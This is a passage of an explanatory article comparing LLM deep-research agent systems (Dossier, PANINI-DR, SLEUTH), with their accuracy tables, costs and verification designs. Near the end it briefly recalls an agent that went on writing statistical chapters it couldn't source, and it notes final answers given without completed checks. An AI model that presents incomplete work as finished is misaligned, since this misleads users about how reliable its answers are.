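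The ledger doesn't account for all of Dossier's advantage. With GPT-oss-20B on 100 questions, accuracy rose in stages:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, no ledger | 33% |
| Ledger, one query per round | 39% |
| Ledger, five queries per round | 51% |
| Ledger, five queries per round, specially trained search | 64% |

Adding the ledger gained 6 points, which could be chance with 100 questions. Going from one query per round to five gained another 12 but required several times as many model calls. The final gain came from training the search tool on other questions from the same benchmark to take the ledger into account. The other methods didn't have this tool.

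Dossier also uses many more tokens than the single agent. With GPT-5-mini, it typically processed seven times as much text per question and generated about 50 times as much. When each spent 25 cents per question on a set of 100 questions, Dossier answered 65% correctly and the single agent 53%. That 12-point gap is a fairer estimate of Dossier's advantage than the 21-point gap in the main test.

### Checking each finding before it is reused

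A ledger entry can still be wrong, and the agent may then base later searches on it. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the state of the research outside any one agent's context and checks each finding before other agents can use it.

One of their examples asks for the age of the US president's wife at the signing of the Camp David Accords. The system can look up the signing date and the president at the same time, while the other facts depend on earlier ones:

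```
president → wife → birth date ──────────────────┐
signing date ───────────────────────────────────┴→ her age
```

The system handles such a question in five steps.

1. A planner draws the graph and leaves a blank for each unknown fact. Each blank comes with a question to search for, the type of answer expected and a statement that the answer must satisfy.
2. Software checks the graph for loops and missing dependencies.
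3. A lead agent assigns the blanks to research agents, which work in parallel where the graph allows.
4. A separate verifier checks each proposed answer against its sources. The sources must support the answer and rule out plausible alternatives. If they don't, the research agent receives feedback and can retry up to five times.
5. The system records the accepted finding with its evidence, and later agents build on it. Code carries out any calculation.

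Rosalynn Carter was born on August 18, 1927, so she was 51 on the signing date, September 17, 1978. If a research agent had proposed Ronald Reagan as the president, later agents could have found Nancy Reagan's correct birth date and calculated her age correctly, but the final answer would still have been wrong. The verifier would reject Reagan because he wasn't president on the signing date.

Turali and colleagues compared PANINI-DR with seven other research systems, all using the same model, GPT-oss-120b. PANINI-DR performed best on average, followed by SLEUTH, which also keeps a record of facts, ranked hypotheses and open questions.

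| Test set | PANINI-DR | SLEUTH |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 150 questions | 73.3% | 57.3% |
| The 50 hardest of these | 52% | 28% |
| FRAMES (combining facts from several sources) | 79.1% | 77.2% |
| MoNaCo (mostly lists, F1) | 54.9% | 55.6% |

PANINI-DR had a large advantage on difficult sets of clues and a small one or none elsewhere. It ranked fifth of eight systems on MoNaCo, where the best scored 61.2%, although its lists contained the fewest wrong items.

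In one experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, replacing the system's plan and stored findings with ordinary notes lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 56.7%. In another, removing the verifier and the citation checks lowered it by 16 points. The verifier's feedback often led to changes. Of 101 proposals that passed after an earlier rejection, 77 had a different answer or different sources. The other 24 had the same answer and sources as before, so the verifier may not have been entirely consistent.

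A good part of the score came from answers to unfinished searches. If the research ends without a final answer, one last model call writes an answer from the evidence gathered so far. Without that call, accuracy was 58.0%, about the same as SLEUTH's. The extra answers were often right, but an agent should tell the user when it hasn't completed all its checks.

PANINI-DR also needs about seven times as much computation as SLEUTH. When the researchers ran SLEUTH eight times per question and took the most common answer, it used slightly more computation than PANINI-DR and scored 64.7%. The remaining 8.6-point gap could be chance with 150 questions. Checking findings along the way may well be a better use of computation than repeating the whole search, but this test alone doesn't establish that.

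### Changing the plan in time

DRIFT can show why a search failed, which helps developers find weaknesses and helps a user decide whether to trust an answer. It doesn't repair the search, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could use its audit to do so. Dossier and PANINI-DR act during the search. A gap in Dossier's ledger leads to a new query, and PANINI-DR's verifier stops a bad finding before other agents build on it.

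In the snooker search, a ledger could have listed the 2021 final as a hypothesis and listed the breaks, the loser's year and the referee's month as gaps. The agent would have had a reason to test the breaks in the next round. PANINI-DR's plan would have tied the year to a blank for the losing player, and the verifier could have rejected Zhao's year because he won.

The information needed to change course is often available in time, as it was in most of the failed team runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

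A plan may leave out a fact that a research agent in PANINI-DR turns out to need. The agent can then stop and suggest a new subgoal, and the planner can add it, change other subgoals and reopen the findings affected, which the dependency graph identifies. If the president changes from Reagan to Carter, the agent has to find the wife, the birth date and the age again, but it can keep the signing date. Turali and colleagues tested plan revision only together with the plan and the stored findings, so its separate contribution is unknown.

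An agent should also revise the plan when a subgoal turns out to be impossible. In the corrosion report, the agent should have dropped the statistical chapters once it learned that it couldn't reach the databases, or told the user that it couldn't produce them. Likewise, an agent doing a lookup should move to a fallback source or report that it didn't find the fact. If several checks on a candidate fail, the agent should look for other candidates instead of searching for more evidence about that one.

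These checks are weakest when the mistake is in the plan. PANINI-DR's verifier compares a finding with its subquestion, so if the planner had written "winning player" where the snooker question says "losing player", the verifier could have accepted Zhao's year. Dossier's gap analysis rereads the original question every round, but the same model may misread it each time. Before answering, an agent can have a separate checker that hasn't seen the plan compare the candidate answer with the question's original wording.
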